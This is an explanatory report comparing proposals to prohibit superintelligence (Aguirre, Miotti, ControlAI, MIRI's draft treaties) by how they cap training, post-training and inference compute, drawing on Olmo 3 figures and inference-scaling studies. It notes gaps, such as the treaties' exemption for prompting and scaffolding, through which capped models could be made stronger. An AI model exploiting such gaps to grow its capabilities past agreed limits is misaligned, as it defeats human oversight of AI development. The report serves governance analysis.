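# Limits on Inference Compute and Post-Training Enhancement in Plans to Prohibit Superintelligence

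## What are inference compute and post-training enhancement?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce outputs, and inference compute is the amount of computation this takes. Post-training enhancement is any improvement in a model's abilities after its main training run, for example through further training on specialized material, access to tools, or software that lets the model try a task many times. Both terms appear in proposals to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at practically every intellectual task. These proposals usually limit the computation used to train a model. Some also limit the computation used to run it, or the changes anyone may make to it after training.

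### One model from training to use

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to predict the next token in a text. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. To write an answer, the computer predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text, so longer answers take more computation.

Most developers do not publish how much computing each stage of building a model takes. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, is an exception. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the chip time used to build the institute's Olmo 3 models. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, is small compared with the leading commercial models, so the way its chip time divides between stages is only a rough guide to theirs.

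In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, and the computer adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. This took about 1.05 million GPU-hours for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. For the most advanced models, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant.

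Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's technical report, describes three steps for the version that reasons before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked examples. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shifts the model towards answers like the better one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

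The institute made two versions from the same base: Instruct, which it tuned to follow instructions and answer directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. The shared base took about 1.12 million GPU-hours, including one round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples. Instruct needed 7,128 more GPU-hours, well under 1% of that, and Think needed 96,561, or about 9%. Nearly all of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which uses most of its resources on inference. Generating the practice attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the energy of Think's own post-training. Morrison and colleagues point out that the chips that generate these attempts do the same work as chips that serve customers. Inference is therefore already part of training, which complicates any rule that treats the two separately.

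The final runs also used less compute than the experiments, failed runs and comparisons, which took 82% of the GPU-hours that went into the Olmo 3 family. That figure excludes the generation of artificial training data on another machine.

Then people start using the model. One answer costs next to nothing compared with training, but a popular model gives a great many answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writes the lifetime computation of a model roughly as

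C ≈ ND + C_post-training + dNI

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions the model answers and I the number of tokens in each answer. For a model of about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, he takes N as 10^12, D as 10^13 and I as 10^3. Use then overtakes pre-training once the model has generated more tokens than it trained on, which happens after some ten billion answers. A service with 300 million users who each ask one question a day gets there in about a month. Ord leaves out constant factors, and since a token costs around three times as much in training as in generation, the true crossing point lies somewhat later. His conclusion survives the correction: commercial systems apparently do spend more on use than on training.

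### FLOP and FLOP/s

A single laboratory can track its compute in GPU-hours, but chips differ, so a law needs a unit that does not depend on the chip. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. FLOP measures the amount of computation and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a computer works, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Many texts write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* addresses this confusion.

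The H100 is an AI chip that many developers have used, including the Allen Institute for Olmo 3. NVIDIA, its maker, lists its speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in AI work, but notes in its datasheet that this figure assumes sparsity (the chip skips multiplications by zero) and that the ordinary speed is half as high. An H100 therefore performs about 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second, or about 10^20 per day. One chip would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 operations, a number that will come up again in European law, while ten thousand chips would need under twelve days. Real workloads run well below the rated speed, so the actual times are longer.

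Because the numbers are so large, people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An increase from 10^24 to 10^26 is two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold. At the chips' rated speed, Olmo 3's 1.12 million hours on H100 chips can amount to at most about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A second way to count compute starts from the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a standard approximation in which training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a run with N weights and T tokens takes 6NT FLOP. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight. A model with 32 billion weights therefore uses about 6 × 10^13 FLOP to generate a plain answer of 1,000 tokens, which an H100 at its rated speed would perform in less than a tenth of a second.

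A limit on inference can be set in FLOP/s, which restricts the rate of computation, or in FLOP, which restricts the total regardless of speed. Under a cap in FLOP/s alone, a user can still do a large amount of computation by running for longer.

### Spending more computation on one task

The easiest way to use more inference is to let the model write more before it answers. Reasoning models, such as Olmo 3 Think, first work through the problem in ordinary tokens, called a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then tried to justify it. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee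 bean. Many products hide the chain of thought from the user, but the computer still has to generate every token of it, and each token takes as much compute as one in the final answer. Ord put an ordinary reply at 1,000 tokens, while an average practice attempt by Olmo 3 Think used more than 10,000. Longer chains of thought are not always better, since some wander or repeat themselves.

Repeated sampling, a cruder method, means asking a language model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. The answers can differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A hundred attempts use a hundred times the compute of one, but they can run side by side on different chips, so sampling need not take longer than a single answer. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^n,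 which is 88% for twenty attempts. A person or program must then recognise the good answer, which is easy when a program can run the code or check the proof, and hard for legal advice.

Agents use inference in a loop. An agent is a model combined with software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a terminal for running programs, and feeds the results back to it. Developers call this software scaffolding. An agent asked to fix a bug may read the files, write a change, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Each step is another round of inference, usually on a longer text than the step before. The scaffolding itself needs hardly any computation, but it lets the model use a great deal.

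Combining these methods multiplies the computation they use. A system that generates ten times as many tokens per step, makes ten parallel attempts and takes a hundred steps uses 10,000 times the computation of a single short reply. Ord pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. How much the extra computation improves a model's abilities varies a good deal with the task.

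Post-training enhancement overlaps with inference compute but is not the same thing. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights, and whoever does the tuning needs the computation for it only once. Scaffolding does not change the weights, but it requires computation each time someone uses it. "Post-training" normally means the developer's work before release, but anyone who has the weights can enhance a model, even years later and without the developer's knowledge.

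### Why computation stands in for capability

A law against superintelligence needs a test for which projects it forbids, and that test has to work before a superintelligence exists. Capability is a poor test because nobody can examine a model before it is trained. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* observes that even after training, it is much harder to prove that a model lacks a capability than to find one it has.

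Computation is easier to handle. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, which are scarce and expensive, and few organisations can assemble enough of them. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so the total can be counted. A developer can also estimate it in advance by using the formula above with the number of weights the model will have and the amount of text that will go through it, and has a strong financial reason to do so before renting the chips.

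Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) made the fullest early case for using training compute in law, defending it as the best available sign that a model deserves a regulator's attention. Their argument rests on scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute rises. Fewer errors tend to go with more ability, and more ability with more risk from misuse or from a model pursuing the wrong goals. They add that the measure is hard to manipulate. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test that triggers regulation, but for a given training method, using less compute yields a weaker model. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. And because compute costs money (they estimate that the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP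 and about $70 million for 10^26), a threshold exempts small firms and universities.

The links from computation to error, from error to ability and from ability to risk are all approximate, so Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* includes estimates that algorithmic progress contributes the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. Heim and Koessler therefore want a threshold to serve as a first filter that identifies models for testing, and they argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A prohibition attaches the heaviest possible duty to the same crude measure. Its supporters can reply that filtering and then testing presupposes a model that is safe to test, and that tests of a superintelligence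 might come too late. That is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't make the measure more precise, so a cap based on training compute has to be low enough to allow for its imprecision.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that measuring a model again after every change by every downstream user would be impractical. The last reason has held up best. Olmo 3 Instruct fits the 1% figure, but Olmo 3 Think, at about 9%, is already well above it. Enhancements that use little compute can also have large effects. By estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, they can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Heim and Koessler proposed testing models in their enhanced form and allowing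 for enhancement when setting the threshold. These measures can work when the threshold is a filter that selects models for further testing, but a ban that relies on the threshold alone has no later test to catch what it missed.

Laws that follow this reasoning set their thresholds by training compute. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act counts more compute than Heim and Koessler advise, because it includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, but only when the developer does this before deployment. Neither threshold includes the compute used to answer users.

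A limit on training constrains a model's abilities only up to the end of training. Those abilities can still grow afterward if someone tunes the model further, gives it better tools or uses more computation on each task.

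## Which plans to ban superintelligence limit more than training?

Plans to ban superintelligence differ on what people may do with a model after training. Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, would also cap the speed at which anyone may run an AI system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, would cap post-training but let people keep running existing models. In 2023, Andrea Miotti, who now leads the campaign group ControlAI, drafted a treaty that would forbid any use of a model whose training exceeded a set amount of computation.

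### Aguirre's two caps

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), makes the fullest case for limiting inference. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) The chapter proposes two hard limits: no more than 10^27 FLOP may go into any AI output, and no system may use more than 10^20 FLOP/s to produce outputs. Governments would impose both limits on whoever hosts AI systems in their territory, and could adjust them later.

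Under the definitions in Aguirre's *Compute accounting technical details* (2025), the first appendix to his essay, data preparation, fine-tuning and the computation for the answer itself all count towards the 10^27, along with the main training run. On paper, then, a developer gains nothing by moving work from pre-training to a later stage.

The rate cap is high, equal to the rated speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. By the rule of thumb of two operations per weight per token, a model with 10^12 weights could generate 50 million tokens a second under the cap. Ord's service with 300 million questions a day would need about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the same assumptions, or 7% of the cap. If the model reasons first and uses 10,000 tokens per answer, the service would need 70%. A single user would hardly ever reach the cap. Whether a company reaches it depends on whether a service with millions of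 customers counts as one system.

The two caps also interact. When one output feeds into the next, Aguirre adds up the computation behind all of them, back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. An agent working alone at the full permitted speed of 10^20 FLOP/s would therefore reach the cap of 10^27 operations in 116 days, and sooner once its training is included.

Aguirre would require companies to report their compute use once it reaches 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, well below the caps. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s is about a thousand H100 chips, or some $5 million worth of the newest NVIDIA chips of early 2025. Companies would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually attach cryptographically attested totals to each output. They would also estimate the energy used and money spent on each output.

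The plan also imposes strict liability, a step between reporting and prohibition, on anyone who builds or runs a highly general, capable and autonomous system. They would have to pay for the harm it does even if they had not been careless. The appendices offer several exemptions, one of which depends only on computation. To qualify for it, a developer must supply credible estimates showing that the system stays under a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. A company running its model would therefore have to report at 10^18 FLOP/s, lose this exemption at 10^19 at the latest, and break the law at 10^20.

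Aguirre also sorts AI systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. A system rises through the first four as it becomes strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. If it is strong in all three, it is in RT-3, and its developer needs approval before training it and must guarantee before release that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. RT-4 covers any model that "also" exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in inference. Training or deploying such a model is illegal until governments agree internationally to lift the cap. The word "also" could mean that RT-4 includes only systems that already qualify for RT-3. However, the chapter states the caps without that condition, and the plan as a whole reads more naturally that way.

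His example of how governments might get there begins with training alone. The US executive branch would ask companies to stop new runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and could drop the request if other countries refused to follow. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chip makers would have to build in controls so that any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. As the last step, the agency and its member states would agree on computation limits that are legally binding in each state. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if someone found a way to guarantee safety.

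### Aguirre's reasons and his doubts

Aguirre's case rests mostly on the scarcity of AI chips, which he compares to enriched uranium. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but only a few companies make advanced chips. ASML builds the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the great majority of them, and a handful of other companies design them. To limit computation, governments would need these companies to cooperate but would not have to surveil every programmer. Aguirre also thinks that anything a treaty prohibits outright should be defined as crisply as possible, and a number of operations is crisper than any description of superintelligence.

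These arguments apply to both training and inference, since both need the chips. For inference, he adds that the most capable systems need huge amounts of computation at both stages, so a cap on each would probably prevent what he calls runaway superintelligence. He does not develop this point further there, or derive the two caps from an estimate of where the danger begins. He says in a footnote that 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a system when he wrote, and that a larger or smaller figure might prove right as people learn how ability grows with computation. He does not explain the choice of 10^20 FLOP/s for inference.

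Like Heim and Koessler, he regards computation as a crude proxy, and he calls a cap "a somewhat blunt tool". He doubts that a cap would stop AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless governments set it quite low. He therefore relies on liability and licensing for everything short of superintelligence, with the caps as a backstop.

Aguirre also expects the caps to become less effective over time. He cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, something that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^25 in three years, and a regulator who wanted to hold capability constant would have to lower the cap every year. Aguirre concedes that a computation limit would not stay useful for long at that pace, and that governments might then have to regulate by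 capability or risk instead.

Falling hardware costs are another problem, because they would bring more and more owners under the rules, eventually perhaps the owners of single chips. The same study found that the cost of a given performance fell by about 30% a year, so the $5 million of chips that triggers reporting in 2025 would cost under $1 million by 2030. He also expects objections about privacy, and admits that in any one country the scheme would look a lot like nationalising computation, though he prefers that to governments merging with AI companies and taking over their models. He argues that the caps would buy time.

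### Bans on using a model

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21. Between the two, anyone who develops or uses a system would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security and formal risk assessment. Above 10^24, states would forbid anyone, civilian or military, to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use the system. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence at any level of computation.

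The treaty therefore restricts inference by banning some models from running, rather than by capping how much compute they may use. Both thresholds refer to the computation used to develop the system. A model above 10^24 FLOP may not be run at all, while one below it may run on any number of chips, provided that it does not amount to human-level AI. The emergency plans that each state must prepare and rehearse likewise cover stopping a training run and cutting off public access to a dangerous model, but not slowing a model down.

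Miotti knew that people can improve a model after training. In his clause on revising the thresholds, he assumes that dangerous systems will need less and less computation, partly because people will discover new prompting techniques. He proposes meetings in Geneva at least once a year to lower the thresholds. With this approach, nobody has to monitor how people run their models. But it works slowly, and a model that was legal to build one year may be illegal to possess the next. If its weights are already public, that ban would be very hard to enforce.

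ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) sets its limits by kind of system. It aims to keep humanity from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions. It has four safety conditions: no AI may improve another AI, be able to break out of its environment, be unbounded, or have enough general intelligence to outperform people at general tasks. Aguirre also endorses the plan, and contrasts its categorical prohibitions with his own graduated restrictions. The plan would channel all frontier development through a single international body, and he thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

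None of the four conditions limits the amount of inference. The condition on AIs that improve other AIs comes closest, since it forbids a particular use of a running model. The condition on general intelligence should cover systems that become superhuman through long reasoning or scaffolding as well as through training. This breadth makes limiting ability directly attractive, but it again requires testing for capability, which is difficult, and the tests would have to include scaffolding. A separate objection to the ban on AIs improving AIs is that it is too costly and unpopular. Its proponents reply that it covers only systems that developers find by mathematical optimisation, not programs that people write by hand. But nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, is found by optimisation.

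### MIRI's ceiling on post-training

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is the most detailed of these texts. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and set a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need advance notice, with all the code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100 chips, without permission.

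The draft defines post-training more broadly than usual, and also counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement came into force. The ceiling on post-training exists because of these older models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so nobody can realistically stop people from using them, but an authority that monitors large clusters can stop people from changing them substantially.

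The Olmo 3 models show roughly what a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would allow. At the H100's rated speed, the extra 7,128 GPU-hours of post-training for the Instruct version come to at most about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the ceiling. The 96,561 GPU-hours for Think come to at most 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times the ceiling, but the true figure is lower, so Think may have landed on either side. A ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would thus leave room for teaching an old model to follow instructions, but would begin to restrict turning it into a strong reasoner. The same training for a much larger model would go well over the ceiling.

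The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, including the current versions of ChatGPT, partly because people benefit from them and partly because access to AI chips gives countries a reason to join. Owners would have to place any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors would check continuously that nobody was using it for illegal training. Aguirre would require permission from an overseer starting at about 60 times that capacity. Smaller clusters would need no monitoring under the draft, which does not limit how many tokens people may generate on the chips they have.

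The draft lets the technical body that runs the agreement limit the speed of chips in FLOP/s, their memory bandwidth or the connections between them, so that inspectors can tell inference from training. If the inspectors cannot tell, the operator must switch the chips off. A provision on manufacturing comes closer to limiting inference itself. It lets the agreement's executive council cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, to keep any country from stockpiling enough to leave the agreement and race ahead. The cap would hold down total inference, but not the amount that anyone could devote to one task.

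Scher and colleagues deliberately left inference uncapped. Inspectors can detect that someone is making a new model much more easily than they can verify that an existing model is not doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence, so controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They judged that the extra intrusion was not yet worth it because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much. They conclude that if governments wait until someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm through inference, they will need to control both training and inference.

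The plan assumes that raising AI capabilities takes a great deal of training computation, but it cites the gains OpenAI's reasoning models make from longer inference as an early sign that this may be changing. A method that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would be "a major risk" to the agreement because it could arrive with little warning. Ordinary algorithmic progress is more gradual, cutting the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year, which gives the authorities time to notice.

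The draft agreement's protection against both is a ban on research. It would restrict work on better training algorithms, on the grounds that limiting only computation would let abilities rise through the algorithms instead. But the restriction has a gap for inference. It covers methods used to create frontier models, including post-training, and expressly excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Scaffolding does not change the parameters either, so the plain wording seems to exclude it too. Anyone could therefore take the strongest model that existed on the day of signing, build better software around it and run it on any chips they could get, subject only to the monitoring of large clusters.

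*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same three numbers, the same permission to run existing models and the same exception for prompting. Its article on research lists what governments would forbid or control: better methods for creating frontier models, training spread over many locations or over consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips or ways of making them. The chip restriction would also slow the growth of inference, since better chips are the main way to get more inference for the same money.

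The two drafts differ mostly in who decides. The book's treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency open to all member states, with a 15-member council that mostly votes by majority. A medium-sized training run may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days. Scher and colleagues' draft puts the United States and China in charge, each with a veto, and requires their explicit approval for every such run. In both drafts, the head of the technical staff can change the FLOP thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. That would help against a sudden advance in training methods, but neither draft has an inference threshold that could be lowered after a sudden advance in inference.

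### The plans side by side

| Plan | Training | Post-training | Inference | Research | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, 2025 | Ban above 10^27 FLOP, reports above 10^25 | Counts towards the same 10^27 | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, reports above 10^18 | No general ban; he would forbid self-replicating and self-improving systems | National regulators and courts, later an international agency |
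| Miotti, 2023 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 | No separate limit | No cap on amount; ban on using any model above 10^24 | Ban on developing human-level AI, no list of forbidden research | Member states, with an agency to follow |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Limit on general intelligence; frontier work in one international body | No separate limit among its safety conditions | No amount among its safety conditions | AI systems may not improve other AI systems | National governments, then international institutions |
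| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22 | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | No cap; existing models may run, in monitored facilities if the cluster is large | Ban on research that advances frontier AI; prompting exempt | Technical body under a US–China council |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, 2025 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, advance reports above 10^22 | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | No cap, as in MIRI's draft | Ban or control, by category; prompting exempt | New international agency and member states |

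Plans that set the same numerical threshold can impose different limits because they count operations differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. AI companies increasingly compute with shorter numbers, which chips process faster, so the counting method can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Aguirre leaves the details to a standards body.

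The largest difference in the table is between training limits of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Aguirre set his limit of 10^27 above every existing model so that no company would have to give anything up when it took effect. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24, just below the models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They argue that nobody knows at what scale danger begins, that the harm from guessing too high would be enormous, and that algorithms will improve before any agreement comes into force. Arms control agreements have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the great powers scrap dozens of warships.

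This difference partly explains which plans cap inference. Under a low training ceiling, new models start out weak and might stay harmless even after a good deal of enhancement. Under a high ceiling, new models may be as strong as any in existence, so a plan that didn't limit inference would leave little margin. This reasoning applies only to new models. MIRI's ceiling does not cover the 50 to 100 models that had already passed it, and long reasoning and good scaffolding would help those models most. For them, the case for leaving inference uncapped depends entirely on the judgement that they are too weak for it to matter.

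### ControlAI on banning data centres

A ban on new data centres would limit inference more crudely, by restricting the number of chips available for computation of any kind. ControlAI opposes such a ban in the United States. Its 2026 publication *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, by Leahy and Alfour, also rejects the deregulation of AI and calls instead for an international prohibition on superintelligence.

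They first argue that a construction ban would not achieve its aim, because companies that could not build would spend their money on algorithms, where the gains have been comparable to those from scale. They cite the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimated that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, originally cost perhaps $43,000 and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. As algorithms improve, existing data centres can run stronger models, potentially even a superintelligence, without any new construction. Companies could also build abroad, and Chinese firms would continue in any case.

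Leahy and Alfour's other argument concerns national power. They distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, meaning the chips, tools and current AI systems that would go into making it. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system threatens the state that builds it as much as anyone else. But armies, scientists and businesses already depend on the precursors, so if the United States gave them up alone, it would weaken itself in the hope that its rivals would do the same.

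So Leahy and Alfour object to acting alone, not to limits on computing as such. They recommend agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, with mutual verification and escalating penalties. Their suggested penalties include export controls on countries that build data centres "above a certain level", and sanctions on countries that automate too much of their economy or let general-purpose AI into the command of their armed forces. These would restrict how much AI a country runs and for what purposes, which is more than most treaty drafts do. But Leahy and Alfour put no number on any of them and propose no cap on inference.

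Their own argument gives a reason to want one. If existing data centres can run ever stronger models, a prohibition that covers only construction or large training runs would not stop AI from advancing that way. They also say that Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from public release in 2026, is already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and that unauthorised people have gained access to it. They are campaigners making a case, and skill at hacking is not the same as the ability to advance AI research, which was what worried Scher and colleagues. But harm from hacking comes from running a finished model, so a limit on new training would not reduce it.

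## How far can more computation at inference raise a capped model?

Aguirre wants a cap on inference and MIRI's draft leaves one out. Their disagreement depends largely on how much a finished model improves when someone spends more computation on running it. The argument for a cap can be set out in four steps:

1. How well an AI system does a task depends on the computation that went into training it and on the computation spent running it.
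2. Extra inference can make up for missing training compute, at a rate that somebody could afford.
3. It can do so over a wide enough range to lift a model that obeys a training cap to the level the cap should keep out of reach.
4. A cap on training alone therefore does not limit what AI systems can do.

Few people now dispute that inference compute matters, and researchers have rough estimates of how much training compute modest amounts of it can replace. Most of the uncertainty is about how far this substitution continues as inference compute grows.

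### Inference compute and measured ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026. It reports tests that AISI and the security company Irregular each ran on hacking tasks, using models from November 2025 and earlier with much larger budgets than testers usually allow. AISI let each attempt run to 50 million tokens, with software that condensed the earlier steps so that the model could keep track of them. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve another 8% or so of the tasks. An average run at the full limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

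If every doubling of inference compute gives the same gain, each further gain takes twice as much additional compute as the one before. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive this pattern in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* from a simplified model that treats reasoning as a partly random search through a network of skills. In their model, long reasoning can also bring out abilities on tasks where adding parameters to the AI system no longer helps. Inference would then sometimes do more than substitute for training.

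AISI cautioned that its result came only from hacking tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested other fields. It gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The models could keep submitting answers until the budget ran out. The table compares the usual testing budget with the largest one in the study.

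| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming in real software projects | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
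| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied so much that the margin (11.0 points) is nearly as large as the average. The programming gains are small partly because they are measured from a high starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead, and reports that going to 10 million raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens produced almost no gain from any starting point.

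AISI also expresses its hacking results as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that pace a sevenfold rise takes about 13 months, so using twenty times the tokens raised the horizon about as much as a year of progress. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, since the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. In May 2026 AISI reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved the suite's longest tasks almost every time even with 2.5 million tokens, so these tasks can no longer be used to measure what a larger budget adds to such models.

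### Ord's exchange rate

None of these results says how much training the extra inference is worth. For that, Ord offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under the rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP if it runs with 10,000 times the usual inference. Ten thousand is four orders of magnitude, so the exponent rises from 24 to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ord rounds the result to 10^27 FLOP. By this arithmetic, a model at MIRI's ceiling could match one at Aguirre's, which is a thousand times higher.

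The result depends heavily on the rate of 0.7. At a rate of 0.5 the same model performs like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, and at 1.0 like one trained with 10^28. Even the lowest of the three figures is ten times the European Union's threshold. A regulator could also use the rule to set a limit on inference. To keep a model trained with 10^24 FLOP from matching one trained with 10^25, the regulator would have to keep growth in inference below 100-fold at a rate of 0.5, about 27-fold at 0.7 and tenfold at 1.0.

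Ord took the range of 0.5 to 1.0 from two older studies. Jones (2021) studied agents that play board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. A longer search uses more computation during play, and Jones examined how far this could replace training. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment with agents that play the board game Hex. For weak agents, a little more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of search replaced one order of magnitude of training, a rate of about 0.6. For strong agents the rate rose above 1, and for perfect players there was no trade-off, because neither more search nor more training could improve their play.

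*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, also covers language models. It gives three estimates for models around the level of GPT-4, depending on the task. The last column divides the saving in training compute by the inference compute used, so that the estimates can be compared with Ord's 0.7.

| Kind of task | Extra inference (orders of magnitude) | Training saved (orders of magnitude) | Rate |
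|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or skills | 1–2 | about 1 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 2–3 | about 2 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 | 0.5–0.8 |

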